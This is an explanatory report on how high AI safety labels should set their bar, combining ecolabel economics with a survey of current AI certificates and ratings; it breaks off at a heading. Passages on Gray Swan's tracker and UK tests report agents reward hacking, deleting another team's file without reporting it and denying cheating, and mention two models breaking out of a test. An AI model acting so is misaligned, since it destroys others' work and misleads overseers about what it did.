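# Should AI safety labels set a bar few meet or one most can meet?

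## What a safety label does and why the height of its bar is disputed

An AI safety label is a public mark or certificate showing that an AI model, a product built on one, or the company behind it meets a published set of safety requirements, called the standard. The bar is how strict those requirements are. The higher the bar, the fewer firms can meet it. Designers of labels for timber, coffee, fish and buildings have argued since the 1990s over how high to set it, and the argument persists because joining is voluntary. A law binds careless firms as well as careful ones, but a firm that finds a voluntary standard too expensive can keep selling without the label or help set up an easier one.

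Buyers need a safety label because they cannot judge safety for themselves. Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck and colleagues, gives the examples of clothes, which buyers can judge before paying, and wine, which they can judge after drinking it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added the credence good, whose quality the buyer may never learn. For example, a driver whose car runs again does not know whether the mechanic replaced a part that was fine, and a buyer cannot tell by looking whether a plank came from a well-managed forest.

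AI safety is partly like this. A hospital that catches its chatbot inventing a drug dose has learned something from experience. But a year without trouble is weak evidence about how the chatbot would respond to an attack nobody has tried yet, or whether it would help someone make a poison. Professional assessors struggle too, because it is still very hard to build tests of AI systems that reliably measure what the assessor wants to know, as the Center for Democracy and Technology points out in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026).

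If buyers cannot tell a careful firm from a careless one, they will pay both the same, and the careful firm will not recover the cost of its care. In the model in Fischer and Lyon's *Competing Environmental Labels* (2014), no firm makes any environmental improvement in a market without labels. Real firms do make some, because laws, lawsuits and reputation also push them. But the model isolates the effect of a label, which lets a firm earn money from something its customers cannot see.

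### From the written standard to the buyer

The chain starts with a scheme owner, the body that writes the standard and licenses the label. It can be a campaign group, an industry association, a state or a company. The best-studied case is the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC). The political scientist Steven Bernstein and the forest policy scholar Benjamin Cashore describe it in *Can Non-State Global Governance Be Legitimate?* (2007), reprinted in the Munk School of Global Affairs' *Munk Monitor* (2011). Environmental and social groups founded the FSC in 1993, after governments had failed to negotiate a binding forest convention. Its members vote in environmental, social and economic chambers of equal weight, and governments have no formal role.

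The scheme owner then writes the standard. The FSC began with nine general principles, later ten, which guide more specific standards for forests in different parts of the world. Next, an outside auditor compares what a company does with the standard, and either certifies the company or lists the improvements it must make to pass. Because the company usually hires the auditor, an accreditor checks whether audit firms are competent and impartial. In Bernstein and Cashore's account, the FSC accredits its own auditors. In many other fields a separate accreditation body does this, and accreditors in different countries assess one another. AI has little of this yet. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues for an accreditor because AI safety claims still rest on tests that companies run themselves or on assessors that companies pick.

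A company that passes may display the label to buyers, who are often other businesses. A furniture maker or supermarket may insist on certified supplies long before shoppers have heard of the certificate. Bernstein and Hannah (2008), in *Non-State Global Standard Setting and the WTO*, attribute the authority of such schemes more to supply chains than to markets at large.

Certificates also differ in what they cover. A management-system certificate shows that a company has certain procedures in place. Certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for how organisations manage AI, are of this kind. A product certificate shows that a particular system met particular requirements. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) recommends joining the two in one scheme. Until that happens, buyers can easily take a management-system certificate as proof that a product is safe.

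### The dilemma

Fischer and Lyon, drawing on Bernstein and Cashore, describe a choice every scheme owner faces. Only a small fraction of an industry can meet a strict standard, but a standard most mainstream firms can meet may be too loose to improve much overall.

Bernstein and Cashore trace the dilemma to the order in which firms join. The first are "model" firms already at or near the standard, since the label costs them little and sets them apart from competitors. The label then covers only a niche and has changed little in practice. To grow, the scheme has to attract the large majority of firms, which stayed out because complying would cost too much. If buyers are not offering more money, the obvious way to attract these firms is to relax the requirements. Campaign groups, meanwhile, conclude that because the early joiners met the standard without much difficulty, it should be treated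 as a minimum and raised.

The two authors think a scheme can escape this dilemma. They argue that companies and campaigners may, over time, come to accept the scheme as the proper place to settle their disputes, and stop threatening to leave whenever a decision goes against them. No scheme had reached that stage when they wrote, and they had not tested their theory. The dilemma itself is better supported, because the early history of forest and coffee labels fits their account of who joins first.

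People who work on labels disagree about how high to set the bar, and one camp wants it within reach of mainstream firms. Cashore makes a careful case for this in *How to Design Effective Non-State Certification Systems* (2015). He argues that a scheme that hopes to dominate its market cannot set requirements so high that the first participants suffer a serious competitive disadvantage, or so low that the label is meaningless. He would give firms that already face tough regulation quick access to the label with no extra hurdles, even though this wouldn't change how they behave. He reasons that their presence builds supply, which encourages demand, which brings in the firms with real improvements to make. On this view, the early leniency is justified only if those later firms join.

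The other camp would keep the bar high and accept having few members. In 2010 the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, reported on a workshop whose participants doubted that certification was the right tool for raising the worst performers in a sector. The participants also expected that loosening a standard to win market share would damage its credibility. Some schemes address the worst performers in other ways, such as a separate check that timber is legal. Cashore himself thinks strict niche labels can serve as models for legislation. Green building councils certified a minority of buildings, and municipal building codes later incorporated their standards.

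Much of the dispute therefore depends on predictions about whether laggards will join once the label is common, whether they will have to change much when they do, and whether a legislature will ever adopt the strict standard. The answers may differ by industry. In any case, Bernstein and Hannah observe that many scheme owners want their standards to become the norm across a whole sector, rather than stay in a niche.

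### What counts as a change in behaviour

Both camps use the idea of "shifting industry behaviour" but can mean different things by it. Here it means the number of firms that join multiplied by how much each changes because of the label. A strict label that leads five firms to make ten units of improvement each therefore shifts behaviour as much as a lenient one that leads fifty firms to make one unit each.

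Most of the difficulty lies in establishing what firms do "because of the label". The campaign group in Fischer and Lyon's model sets its standard to maximise a very similar quantity, the level of the standard times the share of firms that adopt it. This works in the model because no firm would do anything without a label, so everything the standard requires counts as change. Real firms differ in what they already do, and those that already comply are the most likely to apply. Because of this tendency, called selection, a label can gain many members without changing any firm's conduct.

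Suppose a hundred firms sell medical chatbots, and only thirty test every new version for dangerous advice before release. A scheme owner launches a label that requires the test. All thirty apply, and six of the other seventy start testing to qualify. The scheme owner can truthfully announce that 36% of the industry carries the label, but the label changed the behaviour of only six firms. A researcher who later compared the two groups would find that every labelled firm tests and no unlabelled firm does, and might credit the label for the testing at all thirty-six.

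A label can still be useful if the firms that earn it were already careful. Buyers can now find the thirty careful firms, and if they switch to them, the careless ones lose sales. Some of the thirty might also have dropped the test in a bad year if it had earned them nothing. The formula leaves out firms that never join but change anyway, for example because a building code has adopted the standard. Effects like these should be counted, but they are harder to trace, and a scheme owner who claims them should be able to show evidence, such as the code.

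### Demanding, well checked, or dangerous

People who talk about "high" and "low" levels of certification can mean any of three unrelated things.

The first is how demanding the requirements are. A single-level label has one bar that a firm must meet to earn it. A tiered label has several levels, such as silver and gold, and a firm's performance determines which one it earns.

A risk tier groups products by how dangerous they are and determines which requirements apply to them, so a product doesn't earn its tier. A chatbot that books hospital appointments would fall in a low tier, and software that recommends drug doses in a high one. Because each product is judged against the requirements for its own tier, the chatbot could hold gold and the dosing software only silver, even if the dosing software had met far tougher requirements.

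Assurance level describes how deeply and independently someone checked the claim. The dosing software's silver label might rest on the vendor's own word or on months of testing by outsiders with full access, and the requirements on paper would be the same. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raises this problem about the safety accord that six AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026. The accord calls for independent assessment but doesn't define who may carry it out, so two developers could meet the same commitment through checks of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and so has an interest in stricter rules for assessors, but the accord does leave this gap.

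Careful checking doesn't guarantee a demanding standard either. CSRM's *Designing sustainability certification for impact* (2015), a review of certification schemes in mining, found that 80% used third-party checks, while 40% failed to define minimum requirements backed by sanctions. At least 20% must therefore have used third-party checks without defining such requirements.

These scales do affect one another through cost. A firm that wants a label pays to change its practices and to prove that it has. A lenient standard that requires an expensive audit can therefore shut out small companies, just as a strict one can. Desai also raises this risk for smaller AI developers.

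### Who pays for the label

The price premium is the extra revenue or market access that a firm gains from carrying the label. A profit-seeking firm joins when the premium exceeds the cost of meeting the standard and proving that it has done so.

Sometimes the premium is a higher price that the customer pays. ISEAL's *How are sustainability standards driving real-world change?* cites Cambodian farmers who kept receiving premium prices for organic-certified rice during the Covid-19 pandemic, though ISEAL is the umbrella body for certification schemes and so hardly a neutral source. In other cases the gain is market access. A retailer that stocks only certified timber may pay no more for it, and the producer then bears the cost of certification to stay on the shelf. Governments can supply the premium through their own purchasing, and Bernstein and Hannah report that the FSC and others had begun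 to press for this. Campaigners can also create one by threatening a boycott, which would make it more expensive to stay out of the scheme.

These sources of money tend to grow slowly. In the schemes that Bernstein and Cashore reviewed, premiums and demand rose only gradually because producers were scattered and few consumers knew the labels. When the premium doesn't cover the cost, the firm has to pay the rest out of its profit, and most firms in that position will stay away or lobby for a lower bar. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues for certifying AI, but it grants that certification may not change behaviour if buyers do not care enough, and it looks to market conditions and public policy to make certification effective. The problem is worse when the danger is to people other than the buyer. A company choosing a chatbot for its sales team has little commercial reason to pay extra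 to keep strangers from misusing the same model.

The question arises for AI now because companies have promised outside checks before there is agreement on what those checks should require. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord, which commits them to internal controls and independent audits. According to Duball (2026), in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, neither the signatories nor the government announced a way to enforce it. Two weeks earlier, Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, had reported that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release. In June, Connecticut enacted a pilot programme for independent organisations to verify AI systems against goals set by the state. *Toward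 Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) concludes from interviews and pilot trials that existing standards for checking AI are inconsistent and largely private. AIQA Global's *Buyers Can't See How the AI in a Product Is Run* (2026) announced a commercial seal for AI products in November, so any public body that sets a bar later will do so with rival labels already on the market.

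## Where today's AI safety certificates and ratings set the bar

The table shows seven schemes, operating as of December 2026, that offer outside evidence of a company's care over AI. Companies choose whether to take part in ISO/IEC 42001, AIUC-1, AI Verify, STAR for AI and the EU Code of Practice. The owners of the AI Safety Index and the Frontier Hazard Tracker choose whom to rate, and they publish bad results as well as good ones.

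| Scheme | Scheme owner | What it assesses | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies | How an organisation manages its AI | None |
| AIUC-1 | Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that insures AI agents | One AI agent and the controls around it | None |
| AI Verify | A foundation set up by Singapore's government | One AI system, through tests and process checks | None, and no pass mark |
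| STAR for AI | Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body | Security controls of an AI service | Two, by depth of checking |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | European Commission | Documentation, copyright policy and, for the most advanced models, risk management | None, but three chapters |
| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit | Company conduct | Letter grades down to F |
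| Frontier Hazard Tracker | Gray Swan, a security start-up | How models behave in tests | None; it publishes scores |

### Certificates that companies apply for

A company that wants a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, writes an AI policy, assesses the risks of its systems and their likely effects on people, assigns responsibilities and audits itself. It decides which of the standard's listed controls apply and gives reasons for any it leaves out. An outside auditor checks that this management system exists and that staff follow it. The standard sets no limit on how often a model may fail. Two companies selling medical chatbots could both hold the certificate even if one chatbot gave dangerous advice far more often than the other, so long as each company had assessed the risk, decided what to do about it and kept the records.

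Almost any organisation can apply for ISO/IEC 42001 certification. *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*, by the audit firm Sensiba, lists as candidates all organisations that design, develop, use or integrate AI, so a bank that buys its chatbot can hold the same certificate as the company that trained the underlying model. The checks on auditors are stricter than anything the standard requires of a model. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an accreditor watches an audit firm carry out an audit before the firm may issue accredited certificates, and repeats the process every year.

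ISO surveys the number of certificates for its management standards each year. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) gives totals for 16 standards, from 1,474,118 certificates for quality management down to 26 for a standard used in the oil and gas industry. ISO/IEC 42001 is not listed. It was very new at the time. The US accreditor ANAB granted its first accreditation for the standard only in September 2024, according to Sensiba. Even a count of failed applicants would mean little, because an auditor who finds a gap normally lets the company correct it and then issues the certificate.

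AIUC-1 comes closer to testing the product. It applies to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, such as answering customers or editing code. Cabahu's *axigetik*, a listing by a firm that helps applicants prepare, lists 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls. Once a year, auditors review how the company operates. Testers check the agent before certification and at least quarterly afterwards for invented answers, unsafe use of tools and weakness against deliberate attacks. PowerToFly reports in *AIUC-1 explained* that the whole process takes four to eight weeks and that the agents of Cursor, a coding assistant, went through thousands of technical evaluations.

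Fin, a certified vendor, describes the steps in *AIUC-1 Certification*. The applicant closes gaps in its evidence, mitigates the weaknesses found in testing, and then receives the certificate, an audit report and a badge for its website. An applicant that keeps working therefore has a good chance of passing. This isn't a flaw in itself, because when a company fixes an unsafe agent in order to pass, the label has changed its behaviour. But a buyer who sees only the badge can't tell whether the company fixed twenty weaknesses or none. To measure what AIUC-1 achieves, a researcher would need to know the state of each agent on the first day of testing as well as the last.

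The AIUC-1 standard also changes every quarter to keep up with new capabilities and incidents, according to Sensiba, which recently became a provisionally accredited AIUC-1 auditor. Certificates issued in January and October may therefore be based on different requirements.

The Cloud Security Alliance's programme, STAR for AI, has levels. The lowest step is a pledge to follow a set of high-level safety principles, which *Industry Leadership* calls a precursor to Level 1. At Level 1, according to *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*, a company fills in a questionnaire about how it meets the alliance's list of AI security controls, with no outside audit. It can add a badge called Valid-AI-ted, for which software checks the answers. At Level 2, an independent assessor examines the company, usually as an extension of a security or management audit it already undergoes.

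Both levels use the same list of controls, so they are assurance levels, unlike silver and gold. Valid-AI-ted also does little to turn applicants away. When the alliance introduced it for its older cloud scheme, companies that failed got feedback on each control and could revise and resubmit, as SecurityInfoWatch reported in *Cloud Security Alliance brings AI-assisted auditing to cloud computing*. Level 2 takes more effort. Microsoft and Zendesk were the first two companies to reach it, the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) announced that November. The alliance publishes its listings in an open registry, which now also recognises holders of AIUC-1, according to SecurityBrief UK.

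Singapore's AI Verify sets no bar. The government's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched it in 2022 and handed it to a foundation a year later. It consists of free software and a checklist based on 11 principles, including fairness, robustness and human oversight. A company runs the tests on its own system, answers questions about its processes and receives a report that it can show to customers. The software measures, for instance, whether a loan model's error rate differs between men and women, but the company and its customers decide how large a difference they will accept. Because no company can fail, a completed report shows only that the company was willing to examine its system.

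### The EU Code of Practice: three chapters, unequal demands

The EU's Code of Practice is mainly a way to comply with the law, but its public list of signatories also works partly as a label. The EU's AI Act places duties on every company that offers in Europe a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many kinds of task. Independent experts wrote the Code to explain how companies can meet those duties, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. A company that refuses to sign gives up these benefits but must still comply with the Act.

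The Code has three chapters. Under the Transparency chapter, a company fills in a standard form documenting its model, and under the Copyright chapter, it adopts a policy for respecting EU copyright law. Both chapters are open to every provider. The Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few companies whose models the Act classes as posing systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses such a risk.

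The safety chapter is by far the most demanding. It has ten commitments, under which a company writes a safety framework, tests its models for dangerous abilities, protects them against theft and reports serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body. But it leaves much to the company, which sets its own level of acceptable risk and has to justify the choice. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) deals only with Commitment 8, which requires a company to give named parts of its organisation four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The company must also fund those people properly and promote a healthy risk culture. The report came out in October 2026, fifteen months after the Code, because the measure on allocating the four jobs still needed clarifying.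 How high the bar is here depends on how the AI Office interprets these requirements.

Kroet (2025) reported in August that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Commission's list names 21 that signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. These signatures don't show that 21 companies cleared a strict bar, because many of these companies, such as the French start-up Pleias, build small or specialised models. The safety chapter places no requirements on them unless they one day train a much larger model.

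The two best-known holdouts objected to different things. Meta refused to sign any of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which has the heaviest demands, and called the copyright rules an overreach. If strictness alone kept firms out, xAI should have refused that chapter and signed the other two. Its choice seems to have depended on whether a rule affected something its business relied on, in this case the material it trains on. Dividing the Code into chapters let the Commission keep xAI inside the part that concerns catastrophic risk. If the Code had been all or nothing, xAI might have stayed out altogether, though it might also have accepted the copyright rules.

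A second EU code, on marking AI-generated content, had more than 180 organisations on its first list of signatories, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. That is eight times as many as signed the code for general-purpose models, but the difference may come entirely from how many companies each code concerns, rather than from the marking code being easier. Marking rules concern any business that generates text or images with AI, while only a small number of companies build general-purpose models.

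The general-purpose code had little force in its first year because the AI Office could not yet punish anyone. The office gained that power on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews's *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). It can now demand documents, examine models, order changes, impose fines and have a model taken off the market. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

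The enforcers have had critics from the start. In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a test and into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, 高 reports. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), which the Future of Life Institute publishes, reports that by early October the Commission faced complaints about the pace and staffing of enforcement. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Both companies had signed every chapter. Signing did not prevent the incidents or exempt the companies from questions, but it does give the Commission a written list of promises to compare with what happened.

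### Grades for companies that did not apply

The Future of Life Institute works to reduce large-scale risks from technology and has campaigned for limits on advanced AI. Twice a year it asks a panel of outside experts to grade leading AI companies. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven reviewers scored nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. They worked from public documents and a voluntary survey of the companies.

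Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta got a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-. DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI failed. If the institute turned these grades into a label, six of the nine companies would qualify with the bar at the lowest passing grade, three with the bar at C, only Anthropic at C+, and none at B. In existential safety, which concerns plans for keeping control of very capable systems, the best grade was a D+ and six companies got an F, so no company would qualify if the label required at least a C in every area.

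So far, the bar has not led most companies to improve. Meta's grade has risen since the winter 2025 edition, but the grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek have fallen. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), took this as a sign that the labs' voluntary safety system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

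These grades are the judgement of seven people, most of them academics, and the method rewards openness. Information sharing has ten indicators, more than any other area, and a careful but secretive company would do badly in every area because the reviewers would have little evidence. *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (eWeek, 2026) adds that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs in use. A hospital choosing between two models would learn something from the Index about the companies that made them, but very little about the models.

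Of the nine companies graded, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the whole EU Code. Mistral has the lowest score in the Index, 0.33 on a scale where an A is 4.0, while Meta, which refused to sign, came fourth. The Index measures much that the Code doesn't cover, and the July grades predate enforcement, so Mistral may be meeting its obligations. Even so, a buyer who took a signature as a sign of a careful company would have been wrong about at least one of the four.

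### Turning a cheating test into a bar

Product tests offer a more direct way to set a bar, and newly published results can be used to compare the effects of different bars. Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI systems for weaknesses, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December 2026. The tracker covers 17 tests and has reports on 78 models. One test measures reward hacking, which means finding a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system without doing the job properly. Gray Swan gives each agent 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks and averages how often it cheats in each. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it.

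Gray Swan has run this test on 20 models. Five of them show the spread: OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A scheme owner could award a label to every model below a chosen rate. Press coverage of the full list gives exact figures for some models and ranges for others, so three of the counts of how many of the 20 would earn the label are minimums.

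| Highest cheating rate allowed | Of these five, number that pass | Of all 20, number that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | at least 1 |
| 5% | 2 | at least 6 |
| 10% | 3 | at least 8 |
| 55% | 4 | 19 |

A bar at 55% would be nearly worthless as a signal because it excludes only one model. A bar at 5% would be more useful. All six models known to pass it come from OpenAI and Anthropic, and it would give Google, whose Gemini 4 Neon missed by three points, a reason to improve. xAI, which has a model that cheats half the time, may be too far from that bar to try to meet it.

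A label of this kind also has to apply to a particular model, because one company's models can score very differently. Google's models have both the best score outside OpenAI and Anthropic and the worst score of all. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, so a certificate issued to "Claude" would cover one model that fails a 10% bar and one that passes it.

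Chance can decide whether a model near the bar passes. Gray Swan's estimate for Claude Opus 5.5 is 4.1%, with a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%. The model passes a 5% bar, but it might well fail if the test were repeated. If a scheme owner required the whole range to lie below the bar, Opus 5.5 would fail at 5% and pass at 10%. That rule would protect buyers from lucky passes, but it would make the bar stricter than its stated percentage. Adding new scenarios would narrow the range, but testing would cost more.

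An average cheating rate also hides where the cheating happens. A model that cheats every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 scores 4%, the same as a model that cheats once in every 25 runs whatever the task. A company that knew about the first model's weakness could avoid that scenario, but the second model could cheat on any task. The rate doesn't reflect how much harm the cheating does either. Deleting another team's file counts the same as exploiting a flaw in a scoring script that affects nobody.

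Buyers may care about risks other than cheating. Gray Swan also measures how often attackers get past a model's safeguards against helping with weapons. On a single attempt, they succeeded against GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4% of the time for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones, compared with 5.7% and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. The ranking changes for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting it. A label based on cheating alone would lead a company worried about hidden instructions to choose the wrong product.

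Results can also depend on the choice of tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. Gray Swan's best result, 0.8%, is compatible with that, because an agent with that rate would still cheat on about eight tasks a day if given a thousand like Gray Swan's. None of the five models in the British test would have qualified for a label that promised "no cheating".

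### Where the bars lie

Among voluntary schemes, nearly any applicant can complete AI Verify, the Cloud Security Alliance's pledge and the basic Level 1 self-assessment. ISO/IEC 42001 and Level 2 take more time and cost more in audit fees, but an ordinary, well-organised company can expect to pass. AIUC-1 is probably the most demanding for a product, since testers attack the agent and the vendor has to respond to what they find. The EU's safety chapter is demanding as written, but it applies to only a handful of developers, and most of the Western ones have signed it.

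At the other end are the AI Safety Index, where the top company gets a C+, and the British cheating test, where every model fell short. This doesn't prove that the raters are strict and the certifiers lenient, because a certifier's public list contains only companies that applied and passed after fixing their gaps. The Future of Life Institute, which produces the Index, grades companies that never asked for it and can't withdraw. If the nine developers in the Index sought ISO/IEC 42001 certification, most would probably pass, because the standard covers whether they manage risk in an orderly way, while the Index grades whether what they do is enough.

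A label could set its bar between these two groups, at a level some leading developers already meet and others could reach with work. The 5% line in Gray Swan's data is roughly such a bar, at least for one kind of misbehaviour. No scheme owner has based a label on it yet, so nobody knows whether Google would try to get under it or decide that its customers don't care.

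## How the height of the bar decides who joins and how much they improve

Whether Google would work to get its models under a 5% cheating bar depends on what the label would earn it and what the improvement would cost. Fischer and Lyon's 2014 model applies that comparison to a whole industry. We can use it to calculate how many firms a label gains or loses when the bar moves, and when a strict bar does more good than a lenient one.

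### One firm's decision

In the model, the standard s is the amount of improvement a firm must make to earn the label. For a company that sells a medical chatbot, one unit of s might be a round of attack testing and the repairs that follow. Each unit costs a firm θ (theta), which is lower for a company with an experienced security team than for one that must first hire such a team. Meeting the standard costs the firm θ times s.

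Buyers pay p(s) for a product with the label and p(0) for a product without it, so the price premium is p(s) − p(0). The firm joins if the premium is greater than θs. Dividing both by s gives the cutoff, the highest cost per unit at which joining still pays:

θ(s) = [p(s) − p(0)] / s

Every firm with a cost below the cutoff joins and does exactly what the standard requires, because buyers see only the label and would pay nothing for extra effort. The other firms stay out and make no safety effort.

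Fischer and Lyon assume that buyers pay more for a stricter label, but that each further unit of strictness adds less to the price than the one before. The premium per unit of work therefore falls as the bar rises, and so does the cutoff. In their worked example, the premium is ln(1+s), where s is the standard. It is 0.69 at s = 1 and 2.30 at s = 9, so a firm at the higher bar does nine times the work for a little over three times the premium.

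The last piece is F, the share of firms whose costs lie below the cutoff. Total improvement is the standard multiplied by that share:

V(s) = s × F(θ(s))

V is the average improvement across the whole industry, including firms that do nothing. If V is 1.4, the total improvement is the same as if every firm had improved by 1.4 units.

Raising the bar has two effects on V, the total improvement across firms. Firms that stay improve more, but some firms leave and their improvement is lost. When the bar is low, the gain is larger than the loss because many firms stay and those that leave were doing little. When the bar is high, the loss is larger because few firms remain to do the extra work and each one that leaves was doing a lot. The best bar is where the two effects cancel out.

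### When costs differ widely

Fischer and Lyon's example spreads firms' costs evenly from 0.1 to 1.1, so the firm with the highest cost pays eleven times as much per unit as the firm with the lowest. They report results for s = 2.16 and s = 9, and the other two rows follow from the same formula.

| Standard (s) | Cutoff cost | Share of firms that join | Total improvement (V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 59% | 0.59 |
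| 2.16 | 0.53 | 43% | 0.94 |
| 9 | 0.26 | 16% | 1.40 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 5% | 1.04 |

The best bar is 9, which shuts out 84% of the industry but still brings more than twice the improvement of a bar that most firms meet. Raising it to 10 slightly reduces the total improvement. The 14.0% of firms that stay add one unit each, a gain of 0.140 units averaged over the whole industry, but the 1.6% that leave had been doing nine units each, a loss of 0.144.

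This result depends heavily on the firms with the lowest costs. If every firm's cost rose by 0.1, the best bar would drop from 9 to 4 and total improvement from 1.40 to 0.81. As the lowest-cost firm's cost approaches zero, the best bar rises without limit, and the campaign group relies on that single firm for unlimited improvement. Fischer and Lyon assume a minimum cost to rule this out.

### When costs are alike

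Now suppose firms' costs are again spread evenly, but between 0.4 and 0.6, and buyers pay the same premium as before. Fischer and Lyon don't work through this case, so the numbers come from putting the narrower range into their formulas.

| Standard (s) | Share of firms that join | Total improvement (V) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 1.58 | 100% | 1.58 |
| 2 | 75% | 1.49 |
| 3 | 31% | 0.93 |
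| 5 | 0% | 0 |

The best bar is about 1.58, the highest that every firm can meet. Above it, firms drop out quickly as the bar rises because their limits are nearly the same, and none remain beyond about 4. In the industry with widely spread costs, some firms would stay until the bar reached 36.

The spread of costs explains most of the difference between the two examples, though the fall in average cost from 0.6 to 0.5 might explain part of it. If costs run from 0.5 to 0.7, the average is 0.6 again, but the best bar is 1, which 97% of firms meet. The best bar is therefore strict when firms' costs of improving differ widely and lenient when they are similar.

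Fischer and Lyon (2016), in *A Theory of Multi-Tier Ecolabel Competition*, got a similar result from a model with only low-cost and high-cost firms. A campaign group with a single-level label chooses between a strict bar that only the low-cost firms meet and a lenient bar that all firms meet. The group prefers the strict bar when the cost gap is wide or many firms are low-cost. For example, suppose the industry can supply half of all buyers and one firm in five is low-cost. By their formula, the strict bar is better if meeting the same standard costs high-cost firms more than about 2.8 times what it costs low-cost firms. If half the firms are low-cost, 1.3 times is enough.

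A scheme owner who wants to use this rule needs to know how much firms' costs differ, but firms have little reason to reveal their costs. Fischer and Lyon suggest using the sizes of firms in an industry as a rough substitute. For AI, Gray Swan's cheating rates show how far apart models are today, but not what it would cost each developer to close the gap, since a developer with a bad score may never have tried to improve it.

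### What buyers will pay

The best bar also depends on how the premium grows as the standard gets stricter. Fischer and Lyon compare three premium curves, which they call bowed, regular and flat. All three reach a premium of about 2.3 at a standard of 9, but the bowed curve rises more over the first few units and the flat curve rises less. The table combines each curve with costs spread evenly from 0.1 to 1.1.

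| Premium curve | Premium at s = 1 | Premium at s = 9 | Best bar | Share that joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowed | 1.20 | 2.26 | 4.9 | 30% |
| Regular | 0.69 | 2.30 | 9 | 16% |
| Flat | 0.45 | 2.36 | 16 | 10% |

Buyers who want basic reassurance and will pay little for anything beyond it produce a bowed curve. A hospital that needs some certificate to satisfy its purchasing rules is one example. A label for such buyers should be fairly lenient, while buyers who keep paying for each extra step support a stricter one. The pattern is even stronger in Fischer and Lyon's own runs, which use costs bunched around the middle of the range. The campaign group's best bar attracts 80% of firms under the bowed curve, 53% under the regular one and 16% under the flat one.

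The size of the premium matters more than its shape. If buyers in the wide-cost example paid half the premium for every standard, the best bar would fall from 9 to 4, and total improvement would fall from 1.40 to 0.40. If they paid double the premium, the best bar would be 19 and total improvement would be 4.09. A scheme owner facing weak demand is therefore right to lower the bar, but doing so recovers only a little of the improvement lost to weak demand.

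Real premiums are often small or go to someone other than the firm that does the work. Global Seafood Alliance's *Research team behind 'Evolution' paper seek greater accountability, support role of benchmarking* cites Swedish researchers who found that shoppers paid about 10% more for frozen cod labelled by the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC), which certifies wild fisheries, but found no evidence that any of this premium reached the people who caught the fish. If a supermarket keeps the premium, the fishery's cutoff is zero, and the fishery has no commercial reason to join unless the supermarket refuses to buy uncertified fish. Many shoppers also don't notice labels. According to Trellis' *Product ecolabels*, more than 80% of Americans recognised Energy Star, the US government's label for efficient appliances, but in 2014 only 33% of people surveyed worldwide recognised the MSC's.

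### Why an industry association sets a lower bar

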